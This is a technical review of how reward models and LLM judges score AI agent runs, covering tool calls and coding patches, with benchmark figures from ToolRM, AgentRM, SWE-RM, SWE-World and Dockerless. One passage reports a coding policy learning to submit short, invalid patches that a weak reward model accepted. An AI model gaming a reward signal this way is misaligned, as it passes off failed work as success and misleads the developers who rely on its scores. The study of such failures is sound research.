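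The Tencent team examined 53 errors GLM-4.5V made when judging desktop tasks. Faulty reasoning caused 36% of them, and misreading screenshots caused 30%. In one case, the agent struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge didn't notice. In another, the agent had correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size. A better vision model might catch the missing characters, but confirming the file size requires checking the file itself.

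### Scalar reward models or LLM judges

The best scalar model in Plan-RewardBench did about as well on average as the best LLM judge. On hard multi-turn planning, the six scalar models averaged 59.4% and the twelve LLM judges 58.1%. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' description of scalar models as weak at planning. On error recovery, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored highest of all, perhaps because error messages are easy to recognise.

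LLM judges have a clearer advantage on safety refusals. The scalar models scored between 49.0% and 58.5%, all consistent with guessing on 51 pairs, while five of the LLM judges scored 75% or more. The other LLM judges did no better than the scalar models, so a developer can't assume that an LLM judge will beat a scalar model.

Small differences in pairwise accuracy may also matter more in practice than they appear to. Wang and colleagues had a Qwen3-32B agent attempt tasks from a tool-use benchmark four times each, then had different models choose among the attempts. Choosing at random gave a score of 49.3, and always choosing the best attempt would have given 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, or 48% of the possible gain over random choice. Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 52.1, or 23%, although its average on Plan-RewardBench was only 3.5 points lower than Qwen-Plus's.

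A scalar model is therefore a reasonable way to discard the worst of many runs with little compute. For the final choice and for anything involving safety, a developer should use an LLM judge that has done well on similar runs.

### Model size or training data

Size alone predicts accuracy poorly. The scalar model with 27 billion parameters averaged 52.78% on Plan-RewardBench, far below scalar models with 7 or 8 billion. The models also differ in base model, training method and data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

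The desktop runs allow closer comparisons, since several of the models share a base. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5-VL judged 59.6% of runs correctly at 7 billion parameters, 75.4% at 32 billion and 76.5% at 72 billion. With another prompt, the 32-billion version was slightly more accurate than the 72-billion one. Size helped a great deal up to 32 billion parameters, with no clear gain beyond that. The Tencent team suspects that the 32-billion version benefited from extra reinforcement learning, which improved its reasoning.

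Specialised training helped only in some cases. SE-WSM, a reward model trained from the 7-billion-parameter version on 860 runs of 43 Chrome browser tasks, had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, lower than the 59.6% of the model it started from. The published rates imply that both models judged 21 of the 30 Chrome runs correctly, so the training didn't improve accuracy even there. It mainly made the model stricter, and SE-WSM accepted only 20.1% of all successful runs. Training on a broader mix of computer tasks and general reasoning worked better for a different 7-billion model, GUI-Owl, which reached 69.9%. But the 32-billion GUI-Owl scored 73.2%, slightly below its base model, and wrote much shorter reasoning.

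Using a larger judge may also help little when a task allows more than one reasonable answer. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges, from 20 billion parameters to frontier models, assess planned sequences of tool calls. On hard requests, when the judges were not shown a reference answer, all six had between 77% and 82% agreement with a program's scores. The researchers made requests harder by wording them more ambiguously while keeping the same reference answer. A judge could therefore lose points for accepting a different but reasonable plan, and making the judge larger would not fix that.

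The measure behind the 77–82% also gives partial credit for close scores, so it is not an accuracy in the usual sense. A judge that gave every plan full marks would get an agreement equal to the plans' average score, which could be high if most plans were good. Asking the judges to reason step by step changed agreement by at most 0.3 points. Detailed scoring criteria raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and agent, but helped less for another and lowered agreement on that combination's hard requests. Before paying for a larger judge, a developer can try clearer criteria on a few hundred labelled runs and check the results separately for easy and hard tasks.

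## Training reward models for tool calls and general agent tasks

Existing reward models and judges often pick the worse of two agent runs. Several teams have tried to improve on this by training reward models on examples of tool use, ranging from a single tool call to a whole run.

### What makes a tool call right or wrong

A tool call names a function and gives its arguments. Suppose an agent has a function that predicts a person's risk of diabetes from weight in pounds, height in inches and level of activity. A user asks about a lightly active person who weighs 150 pounds and is 5 feet 10 inches tall. The correct call is:

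`diabetes_prediction(weight=150, height=70, activity_level="lightly active")`

A sample prompt published by Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, contains a near miss:

`diabetes_prediction(weight=150, height=68, activity_level="lightly active")`

The near-miss call has the right function, the right format and a plausible height. The error is apparent only after converting 5 feet 10 inches to 70 inches. A reward model trained on chat replies has mostly learned to compare qualities such as clarity and detail. The two calls are equal in these qualities, so the model could easily prefer the wrong one.

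Sometimes the agent shouldn't call a tool. For example, if a tool requires a weight and the user hasn't given one, the agent should ask for it, even though a call with a guessed weight may look more helpful.

A program can score a tool call if the developer knows the correct one. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if both the format and the call are correct, and 0 otherwise. *ToolRL* (2025) compared many finer-grained reward designs, and the one it recommends beat supervised fine-tuning by 15%. A reward model is useful for requests without a known correct call, such as those from live users.

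### IBM's ToolRM

Two unrelated projects share the name ToolRM. IBM's version, from September 2025, is a set of scalar reward models that score one or more calls, given the list of tools and the conversation so far. To build the training data, Agarwal and colleagues took requests with known correct calls from public datasets and had 11 open-weight models answer them. They paired the correct output for each request with one incorrect output. The resulting dataset has 180,000 pairs: 85,000 from single-turn requests, 85,000 from conversations and 10,000 in which the agent lacks what it needs to make a call.

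The team trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls them towards opposite sides of zero. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the history term f. The penalty does, but it pulls f towards the same value for every history, including botched ones.

The same team's benchmark, FC-RewardBench, has 1,500 single-turn requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), each with a correct and an incorrect call. Of the incorrect calls, 43% have a wrong argument value, 27% have a wrong function name and 16% have the wrong number of calls. Only 8% have missing required arguments, unexpected arguments, wrong types or broken formats, which checking calls against the tools' declared parameters would catch.

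The 7B and 14B models beat every other model tested, including six LLM judges with 70 to 685 billion parameters that all scored above 80%. Most of the eight general reward models did worse than the judges. But many of the incorrect calls may be easy to spot, because a model with only 0.5 billion parameters made 46% of them.

Across 11 reward models, accuracy on FC-RewardBench had an average correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 results on other tool-calling tests. Three of the 11 were versions of ToolRM, which may account for part of the correlation.

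The weakest policies gained most from best-of-32. When the 14B reward model selected the answer, Qwen3-0.6B's average over five tests rose from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B achieved with a single answer. A strong 32B policy gained only 2.1 points. Using the small policy this way doesn't necessarily save compute, because the 14B model has to score 32 candidates for every request.

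On multi-turn tasks, all five Qwen3 policies tested improved with the 14B model, but all four xLAM-2 policies, which specialise in tool calls, got worse. The 8B xLAM-2 model fell from 67.0% to 61.6%. The baseline was the policy's most likely output, so part of the loss could come from sampling less likely calls.

Choosing outputs with ToolRM also led to more needless calls. On single-turn tasks, it reduced Qwen3-1.7B's errors from 742 to 573, but errors on requests that no available call could satisfy rose from 185 to 210. Only 6% of the training pairs covered such cases, and sampling 32 outputs makes it more likely that at least one contains a needless call ToolRM could pick.

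Agarwal and colleagues also used the 14B model to filter training data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.0% on six tests before fine-tuning, 61.0% after training on 16,000 examples and 62.5% after training on the 8,000 that scored highest. Training on a random 8,000 gave 58.4%. The filtered set's advantage over the full set came entirely from two tests, API-Bank levels 1 and 2. On those tests, fine-tuning with the filtered data did not improve on the original model.

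### Alibaba's ToolRM

The other ToolRM is a generative reward model that chooses between two possible replies. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, introduced it in *One Model to Critique Them All*. They cut agent runs from seven public datasets into segments, each ending with an assistant message. Five models then wrote alternatives to that message, and a program compared the tool calls in each alternative with those in the original.

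An alternative scores 0 if it has the wrong number of calls or repeats a call exactly. Otherwise, the program matches each correct call with the most similar call to the same function and computes:

`match = identical arguments / all distinct arguments in either call`

The final score is the average match, and a call to the wrong function counts as 0. The near miss in the diabetes example matches two of three arguments exactly, so it scores 0.67. A height of 7 inches would also score 0.67, because the rule doesn't measure how wrong a value is. The rule would penalise "NYC" where the original has "New York".

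Li and colleagues discarded contexts in which every alternative was perfect, since there was nothing to compare, and contexts in which none was perfect, because the original message might be wrong. From the rest, they selected 30,000 pairs with different scores, favouring complex calls and balancing the data sources and the sizes of the score gaps. Replacing this selection with random sampling lowered accuracy by 4.6 points.

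The team first trained a model to predict the scores directly, but it learned to imitate their distribution instead of analysing the calls. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on pairs of replies, with a reward of 1 for choosing the better one. As in IBM's training data, both replies in a pair always follow the same history.

Li and colleagues considered FC-RewardBench too easy for strong models and limited by its single-turn tasks. Their own benchmark, TRBench, has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 BFCL tasks, including multi-turn ones, with errors made by seven strong models. A judge has to be right in both orders to get credit, so one that guesses independently each time scores 25%. A scalar model's choice doesn't depend on the order, so guessing gives it 50%. The table shows accuracy (%):

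| Model | All pairs | Multi-turn pairs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | 57.6 | 33.5 | 25 |
| The same model after training (ToolRM) | 71.9 | 52.1 | 25 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 64.2 | 41.0 | 25 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | 70.2 | 59.8 | 50 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (scalar) | 71.2 | 61.2 | 50 |

The training clearly helped, but some of the gain may come from choosing more consistently when the order of a pair is reversed. Claude's score could likewise correspond to an average accuracy of up to 82% across both orders. For a developer choosing a scorer, the most useful comparison is with InternLM2, a general scalar model that roughly matched ToolRM overall and did better on multi-turn pairs.

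In the version published in July 2026 as *ToolRM*, Li and colleagues report gains of up to 17.94% from training. They also show that the data can be used to train scalar models and that ToolRM can support reinforcement learning.

The original experiments also tested ToolRM on 823 tasks from another benchmark, ACEBench. When ToolRM chose among 16 answers, a 4B policy's accuracy was 3.2 points higher than with a single answer and 1.3 points higher than when the untrained judge chose. Letting the policy revise its answer using a written critique from ToolRM raised accuracy much more, by 11.4 points. Critiques from the untrained judge raised it by 9.4 points, so the main benefit of training was shorter output, which fell from an average of 3,211 tokens to 1,111.

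### AgentRM: learning the value of a situation

Both versions of ToolRM need a correct call to compare against. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead learns from how runs ended. It compares three ways of scoring a run, all based on 8B models.

The method they call explicit reward modelling uses tree search to estimate how well a run is likely to end from each point:

1. Fine-tune a policy on some expert runs so that it can attempt the tasks.
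2. From a given point in a task, sample several next actions and play each one out to the end.
3. Set the value of each point to the average final reward of the runs that continue from it.
4. Explore further from the promising or rarely visited points, and update the values.
5. Train a reward model to predict these values from the record so far.

If four runs continue from the same point and three succeed, that point's value is 0.75. Every history gets its own target, so the history term f no longer cancels. In the flight example, the record where the agent has already cancelled the old ticket should get a lower value than the one where it still has the ticket.

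Implicit reward modelling skips the tree search. It trains a model on the final rewards of complete runs, then derives a reward for each action from how much the training changed that action's probability:

`step reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)`

The third method was a prompted LLM judge without any training.

Xia and colleagues trained the reward models on an online shop (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and science experiments (SciWorld), then used them to choose among five runs. The table gives average scores, with simple averages over tasks in the middle columns:

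| Method of choosing | Three training tasks | Six unseen tasks | All tasks, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 52.5 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| Prompted judge | 48.0 | 49.8 | 52.1 |
| Implicit rewards | 52.6 | 49.3 | 54.7 |
| Values from tree search | 60.1 | 56.7 | 61.5 |

Tree-search values clearly performed best, and they helped at least as much on unseen tasks as on the training tasks. They improved scores on five of the six unseen tasks, all except a set of planning puzzles. The same reward model raised the average score of a 70B policy by 12.6 points. The judge was a small model that is now old, so its result is weak evidence about current judges.

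A separate experiment tested transfer from a single task. Xia and colleagues trained either the policy or a reward model on one task, then measured the change in score on all three:

| Trained on | Change on | Trained policy | Trained reward model, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | WebShop | +3.6 | +9.0 |
| | ALFWorld | −34.3 | +5.7 |
| | SciWorld | −44.4 | +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | −8.4 | −2.1 |
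| | ALFWorld | +36.5 | +7.0 |
| | SciWorld | −33.2 | −0.1 |
| SciWorld | WebShop | −42.7 | 0.0 |
| | ALFWorld | −35.1 | +4.8 |
| | SciWorld | +20.9 | +14.4 |

On tasks outside its training, the policy lost 33 points on average, while the reward model brought an average gain of 4. A policy fine-tuned on one task may start writing actions that don't exist in another. A reward model can only choose among runs from an unchanged policy, which limits the damage. On ALFWorld itself, training the policy brought a gain five times as large as the reward model's.

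The ALFWorld reward model transferred worst, perhaps because its training runs were labelled only as successes or failures. The other two tasks gave partial credit for progress. On most of the nine tasks, a reward model trained on all three training tasks did better than the models trained on only one.

### Agent-RRM: a score and a critique

Tree search requires the developer to be able to reset the environment to an earlier state. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, avoided this requirement by having a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, label complete runs. Their reward model, Agent-RRM, takes one run as input, without the correct answer, and generates its reasoning, followed by a short critique of the run's flaws and a score from 0 to 1.

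To train Agent-RRM, Fan and colleagues collected runs from several models of different sizes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 28,000 labelled examples, then continued with reinforcement learning on 90,000. GPT-OSS-120B produced the labels, so Agent-RRM may learn that model's mistakes.

The team then tested the critique and the score separately. In one version, an untrained agent reads the critique of its first attempt and tries again. In another, the score supplements the reward for a correct answer during training:

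`reward = correctness + 0.3 × score`

If correctness is 1 or 0, a wrong answer gets a reward of at most 0.3, never more than a correct one gets. The score matters most when every attempt at a question fails, because correctness then gives the policy nothing to learn from.

The full version uses both parts. During training, the agent makes a first attempt, reads the critique and makes a second, and learns from the rewards of both. After training, it works without critiques. Accuracy (%) on four of the 12 benchmarks was:

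| Agent (all based on Qwen3-8B) | GAIA, text only | WebWalkerQA | xbench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 46.7 |
| Untrained, with critique and second attempt | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 56.7 |
| Trained on correctness | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 50.0 |
| Trained on correctness and score | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| Trained on correctness, score and critiques | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 60.0 |

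The first three benchmarks test general assistance and web search, and AIME is a mathematics competition. Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement on the search tasks. Adding the score raised results on those tasks by a further 2 to 9 points, and adding critiques raised them by another 1 to 7. The GAIA percentages imply a set of 103 questions, so the 6.8 points from critiques correspond to seven questions. The full version also trains on twice as many attempts as the score-only version, which could explain part of its lead.

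The experiments don't test the reasoning separately, so its contribution is unknown. Performance varied little with the score's weight between 0.2 and 0.4, and fell slightly at 0.5.

The weight offers less protection than it seems to, because the training method divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, the 0.3 cancels out. Suppose half of the failed attempts score 0.50 and half score 0.52. Their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the attempts had been correct and all the scores were equal. Noise in the reward model's scores can therefore strongly affect training on the hardest questions. Ignoring score differences below a set size could reduce this risk.

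### Choosing labels and wrong examples

The labels should match the decision the reward model has to make. Pairs of calls with the same history are enough to train a reward model to choose the next call, and a program can label them cheaply wherever a correct call exists. Training one to compare whole runs requires labels that differ between histories. Tree-search values are the best-supported option if the environment is a simulator that can be reset and score the final result. A real booking site can't undo a cancelled ticket, so the developer needs people or a strong judge to label complete runs there.

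Wrong examples should come from the policy itself and from other models of similar or greater strength, since very weak models make errors that are too easy to detect. Someone should check a sample of the rejected calls before training, because requiring an exact match with a reference call also rejects valid alternatives. The data should also include many requests for which no call is right, paired with requests that require one, because otherwise the reward model could learn to favour making no call.

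The results of the untrained Qwen3 judge and InternLM2 suggest that a general model is often good enough to write critiques or choose among a few calls. Training a small reward model makes more sense when it will score millions of calls, or when the tools follow conventions that a general model gets wrong. Developers should check that the trained model beats a current LLM judge on their own tools, since the judges in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier.

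## Training reward models for long coding runs

A coding agent's work is easier to check than most agents' work because a developer can run the code. The agent receives a bug report, explores the project, edits some files and submits a patch, a list of its changes. The developer then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. The second group already passes and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken something else.

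Several teams have nonetheless trained reward models to score coding runs. Most report results on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from public Python projects, each checked by people for suitability.

### Why use a learned score when tests exist

Tests return only a pass or a fail, so the policy learns nothing from a hard task if every run it samples fails. If each run has a 5% chance of success, all the runs in a group of 16 fail 44% of the time.

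Passing the tests also doesn't show how the agent reached its solution. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that agents may call the same tool repeatedly or introduce errors and later fix them. It uses a generative reward model with written criteria to pick the best of several continuations.

Some tests pass incorrect patches or fail correct ones. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. One agent corrects the leap-year rule, and another makes the program skip that date. If the test only checks that the program no longer crashes, both patches pass. A correct patch can fail if the test instead requires an error message with wording that wasn't in the report.

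Often there are no usable tests. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, extracted 64,689 tasks from 358 projects but ended up with runnable tests for only 2,438 tasks from 11 projects. A project's tests need the right versions of its supporting software, and setting this up took about 200 hours of human work. The resulting images, which package each task with its software, fill 6 terabytes. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, add that many private and older codebases have no reproducible setup or no adequate tests.

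Where good tests exist, they have strong advantages over reward models. A test runs the code, while a reward model predicts from text what the code would do, and persuasive comments in a patch don't affect a test's result. Tests are also quick once the setup exists. In training by Zeng and colleagues, an agent's run took 2,308 seconds on average, while each of the three rewards they compared, including tests, took about 180 seconds or less to compute.

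Research from late 2026 still relies on tests. *FC-SWE* (2026), an October study of how agents learn from failed attempts, uses the official test procedure throughout so that a change in reward can't explain its results. The reward models described below were also trained on test results, so their developers needed working tests for at least some projects.

### From SWE-Gym to SWE-RM

Pan and colleagues trained an early reward model for long coding runs in December 2024. They sampled runs on SWE-Gym, labelled each one by whether it passed the tests, and trained a model to estimate the chance that a run had succeeded. Their 32-billion-parameter policy solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, and 32.0% when they used the reward model to select among several attempts. *R2E-Gym* (2025) then combined learned scores with tests.

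SWE-RM, which Shum and colleagues introduced in December 2025, follows the SWE-Gym approach with far more data and a longer context window:

1. Have three policies (two sizes of Qwen3-Coder, called Flash and Max, and Claude 4 Sonnet) attempt tasks from four public datasets. This produced over 400,000 runs of up to 100 steps.
2. Label each run as a success or a failure by running the tests that a correct fix should turn from fail to pass.
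3. Discard incomplete runs, runs with broken tool calls, and tasks that no run solved, since their tests may be unfair. About 100,000 runs remained.
4. Give the model the full run and the final patch, ask whether the agent resolved the request, and train it to answer YES or NO.

The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. At scoring time, the developer reads the log probabilities that it gives to the two answers, l_yes and l_no, and calculates:

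`score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))`

Suppose l_yes is −0.36 and l_no is −1.61. The model gives YES a probability of 0.70 and NO a probability of 0.20, with the other 0.10 spread over other words. The score is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) = 0.78. A plain YES would not show how likely the model rated that answer, so two runs that both got a YES would tie.

As in AgentRM, each record has its own label, so the history term f doesn't cancel.

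Shum and colleagues had SWE-RM choose among 32 runs per task, which raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% for Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Max. Choosing with model-written tests worked much less well, with the better of two such methods reaching 54.6% for Flash and 67.6% for Max. This provides little evidence about choosing with the official tests, which neither method could use.

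### Training data and context window

When a reward model was trained on fewer than 5,000 runs, the success rate of best-of-N selection could fall as the number of candidates grew, probably because the model sometimes scored unfamiliar failures too highly. With more than 20,000 training runs, the success rate generally kept rising with more candidates. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 runs added little to best-of-N results but kept improving the model's ability to separate successes from failures. The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 training runs, about seven times as high as with 100,000.

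**Successes and failures.** With the total number of runs fixed, Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successes to failures. These are the results on runs by Max:

| Successes : failures | AUC | Calibration error | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

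They chose a 2:1 ratio of successful to failed runs. The ratio hardly affects best-of-32 results, where differences of a point or two on 500 tasks could be chance, but it greatly affects calibration. A likely reason is that the reward model learns how common success is in its training data. At 1:8, only 11% of the training runs succeeded, while Max succeeds 67% of the time. That gap of 56 percentage points is close to the measured calibration error of 0.541. At 2:1, 67% of the training runs succeeded, which matches Max's success rate.

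If this explanation is right, a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures suits Max in particular, and a developer with a weaker policy should use fewer successes or correct the scores afterwards. To correct them, the developer converts each score to odds and multiplies by the odds of success in use divided by the odds in training. If the odds are 1:8 in training and 2:1 in use, the multiplier is 16, so a score of 0.2 (odds of 1:4) becomes 0.8 (odds of 4:1). This doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUC stays the same.

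**Sources of runs.** Training on a mix of runs from Claude and the policy being scored raised AUC by about 0.02 compared with using either source alone, for both Flash and Max, but didn't improve best-of-32 results for Max. SWE-rebench was the best single dataset, and adding two others didn't change best-of-32 results. A developer with one good source of tasks may gain more from varying the policies that generate the runs than from adding datasets.

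**Context window.** A run that doesn't fit in the window gets no score, so the reward model can't choose it. For runs by Max, the effect was large:

| Context window (tokens) | Runs that fit | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

A single attempt succeeds 67.0% of the time, and a reward model with a 32,000-token window barely improved on that. About three quarters of the runs are between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens long, too long for that window. The last step in the table, doubling the window to 256,000 tokens, made room for only 0.5% more runs but raised the success rate by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. This gain is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance.

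The size of the context window probably also explains much of SWE-RM's lead over older reward models. SWE-Gym's model has a 32,000-token window. Its AUC on runs by Flash was 0.776, almost the same as SWE-RM's 0.783, but its best-of-32 result was only 51.2%, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM. Before comparing reward models, a developer should measure what share of the policy's runs fit in each one's window. According to Shum and colleagues, a model with a 256,000-token window needs about twice as much GPU memory as one with a 32,000-token window.

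### Two reward models with equal best-of-N gains

Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models, A and B, in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, A raised the success rate by 4.7 points and B by 4.5, so a developer who ran only that test would have considered them interchangeable. In reinforcement learning, the policy improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

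The two models differed in ways that the best-of-N test did not show. A's AUC was 0.095 higher, so B scored the failed run above the successful one in about 10 more of every 100 success-failure pairs. A's calibration error was about a third of B's. B often gave low scores to successful runs and high scores to failed ones.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two of four runs succeed:

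| Run | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Success 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Failure 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Failure 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Best-of-4 picks success 1 with either model. Reinforcement learning uses all four scores, and the method in these experiments calculates advantages the same way Agent-RRM's training does. With model B, failure 1 gets an advantage of +0.85 and success 2 gets −1.13, so training reinforces a failed run and discourages a successful one.

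Models A and B were each trained on 20,000 runs, with the same context window. A's runs came from several policies and datasets, with two successes for every failure. B's runs all came from Claude on SWE-rebench, with one success for every four failures. The training data was therefore enough to make the difference, but the comparison doesn't show which of these differences in the data mattered.

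It also can't separate the effect of AUC from that of calibration, because B was worse on both. The order of the scores may well have mattered more. The method subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, so halving every score or adding 0.1 to each worsens calibration but leaves every advantage unchanged. Miscalibration can do harm under this method only if it varies between runs of the same task.

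Shum and colleagues also argue mathematically that a perfectly calibrated score produces, on average, the same policy update as the true result. This can't hold in general, because a reward model that gives every run the same score can be perfectly calibrated but provides no signal for improving the policy.

For this kind of training, a developer should therefore first calculate AUC within each task and then do a short trial run. One pair of reward models is too little evidence to set a minimum acceptable AUC.

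### Adding the learned score to the tests

Instead of replacing the tests, Shum and colleagues got their best results by adding SWE-RM's score to the test result:

- a run that passes the tests gets 1 + score
- a run that finishes but fails gets the score alone
- an unfinished run gets the score − 0.5.

Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed run can't get a higher reward than one that passes. The score only ranks runs within each group. But if all 16 runs fail, tiny differences in the score can produce large advantages, as with Agent-RRM.

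They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each kind of reward and tested it with one attempt per task. With tests and SWE-RM together, it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. SWE-RM alone gave faster progress at first but levelled off at a lower result than the combination. The table shows success rates (%) on four other benchmarks:

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
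|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 tasks and could partly be chance. But the combination also beat tests alone on all four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points, so it probably helps a little.

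A bad reward model lowers a policy's score much more than a good one raises it. The reward model in the last row chose among candidates about as well as the others but had a lower AUC and poor calibration. Shum and colleagues trained it on only 5,000 runs, all by Claude. The policy trained with it scored 50% to 63% as high as the policy trained on tests alone. A developer who has reliable tests but can't measure a reward model's AUC is better off using the tests alone.

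### Predicting what the tests would do

SWE-RM reads the whole run and gives a reward without explaining it. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) instead trains a reward model to substitute for the test program. It receives the issue, the agent's patch, the reference fix and the text of the tests. It reasons about how the patched code would behave, writes a report of which tests pass, and gives a reward of 1 only if they all do.

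To get training data for this, they recorded real test results for thousands of patches. They then gave a stronger model each patch with its true result and asked for reasoning that led to that result without revealing that the result was known in advance. Another model filtered out any reasoning that did reveal this.

The 72-billion-parameter version predicted the real test result for 77.0% of patches, and the 32-billion version for 75.4%. Judging by the published rates, both passed about 27% of the patches that fail the real tests. Training them may not have been worth the effort, since GLM-4.7, a general model, reached 76.8% with only a prompt.

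In a comparison with 4,000 training examples, reasoning raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. When Sun and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a version that did not reason, the policy's runs became much shorter after step 20 because the policy had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model passed. With the reasoning version, training remained stable and raised a 32-billion-parameter policy from 52.0% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

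The same reward model raised that policy to 68.2% by choosing among eight runs, while two older reward models reached 59.4% and 59.6%. The comparison is unfair because the SWE-World model had the reference fix and the hidden tests. Nobody has a reference fix for a new bug, so the 68.2% doesn't show what a user could expect. But in training the fix is usually available, because the tasks come from bugs that programmers have already repaired. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 such tasks from 3,763 projects without having to get any of them running.

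Dockerless (Zeng et al., June 2026) also needs the reference fix but not the tests. It generates two to four questions, such as whether other code depends on the function the agent changed, then searches the project for answers and scores the patch. In one case, an agent's fix was correct but took a different form from the reference. An older reward model from the DeepSWE project scored it 0.035, while Dockerless scored it 0.996.

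Zeng and colleagues compared AUC on two balanced sets of runs:

| Reward model | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 0.721 |
| GPT-5.4 (LLM judge) | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| GLM-5 (LLM judge) | 0.732 | 0.625 |
| DeepSWE's reward model | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| SWE-Gym's reward model | 0.610 | 0.537 |

On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, general judges did better than the older trained models, but the comparison did not include SWE-RM. Searching the project helped less than one might expect, since Dockerless already reached 0.783 on SWE-bench Verified without searching.

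AUC depends on the test set, so a developer can't compare AUC figures from different papers. SWE-Gym's model scores 0.610 here but scored 0.776 and 0.752 in the tests by Shum and colleagues, which used 32 runs for each task.

In reinforcement learning, Dockerless came close to real tests. The table gives success rates (%) for the same 9-billion-parameter policy before and after training:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
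|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE's reward model | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

All the gains are small, so the experiment is weak evidence that Dockerless and tests are equally good. But it suggests that a reward model with an AUC of 0.67 on such runs is too weak to be worth training on.

### Using a general model's score probabilities

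A developer who lacks labelled runs can get a finer score from an existing LLM judge. An ordinary judge writes a rating, such as 5 out of 5, and the developer discards everything else. In July 2026, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, proposed using the probability of every possible rating:

`score = sum over ratings of (probability of rating × rating)`

Suppose a judge gives run A a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, and gives run B 55% and 45%. If the judge reported only its most likely rating, both runs would get a 5. The expected rating is 4.70 for A and 4.55 for B, so A ranks higher. SWE-RM's score is the same calculation with two ratings, YES counting as 1 and NO as 0.

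Kwok and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The ordinary judge gave tied ratings to 26.7% of pairs, and the new method gave none. In one pair, both agents rewrote a slow database query, but only one properly checked that its version returned the same results. Over 100 attempts at judging this pair, the ordinary judge rated the correct run higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. The expected rating, on a 20-point scale, was higher for the correct run 77 times and for the failed run 23 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, so the rating probabilities contained useful information.

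Averaging 16 evaluations also raised pairwise accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Judging three criteria separately (whether the run meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors) gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion alone.

The method compares runs in pairs. To avoid comparing every pair, it first compares each run with two others, then compares every run with only the few that did best. For 16 runs and three top runs, this takes at most 58 comparisons instead of 120. In a test with 20 runs per task, this shortcut succeeded 66.2% of the time, against 67.4% for comparing every pair and 52.6% for a single attempt.

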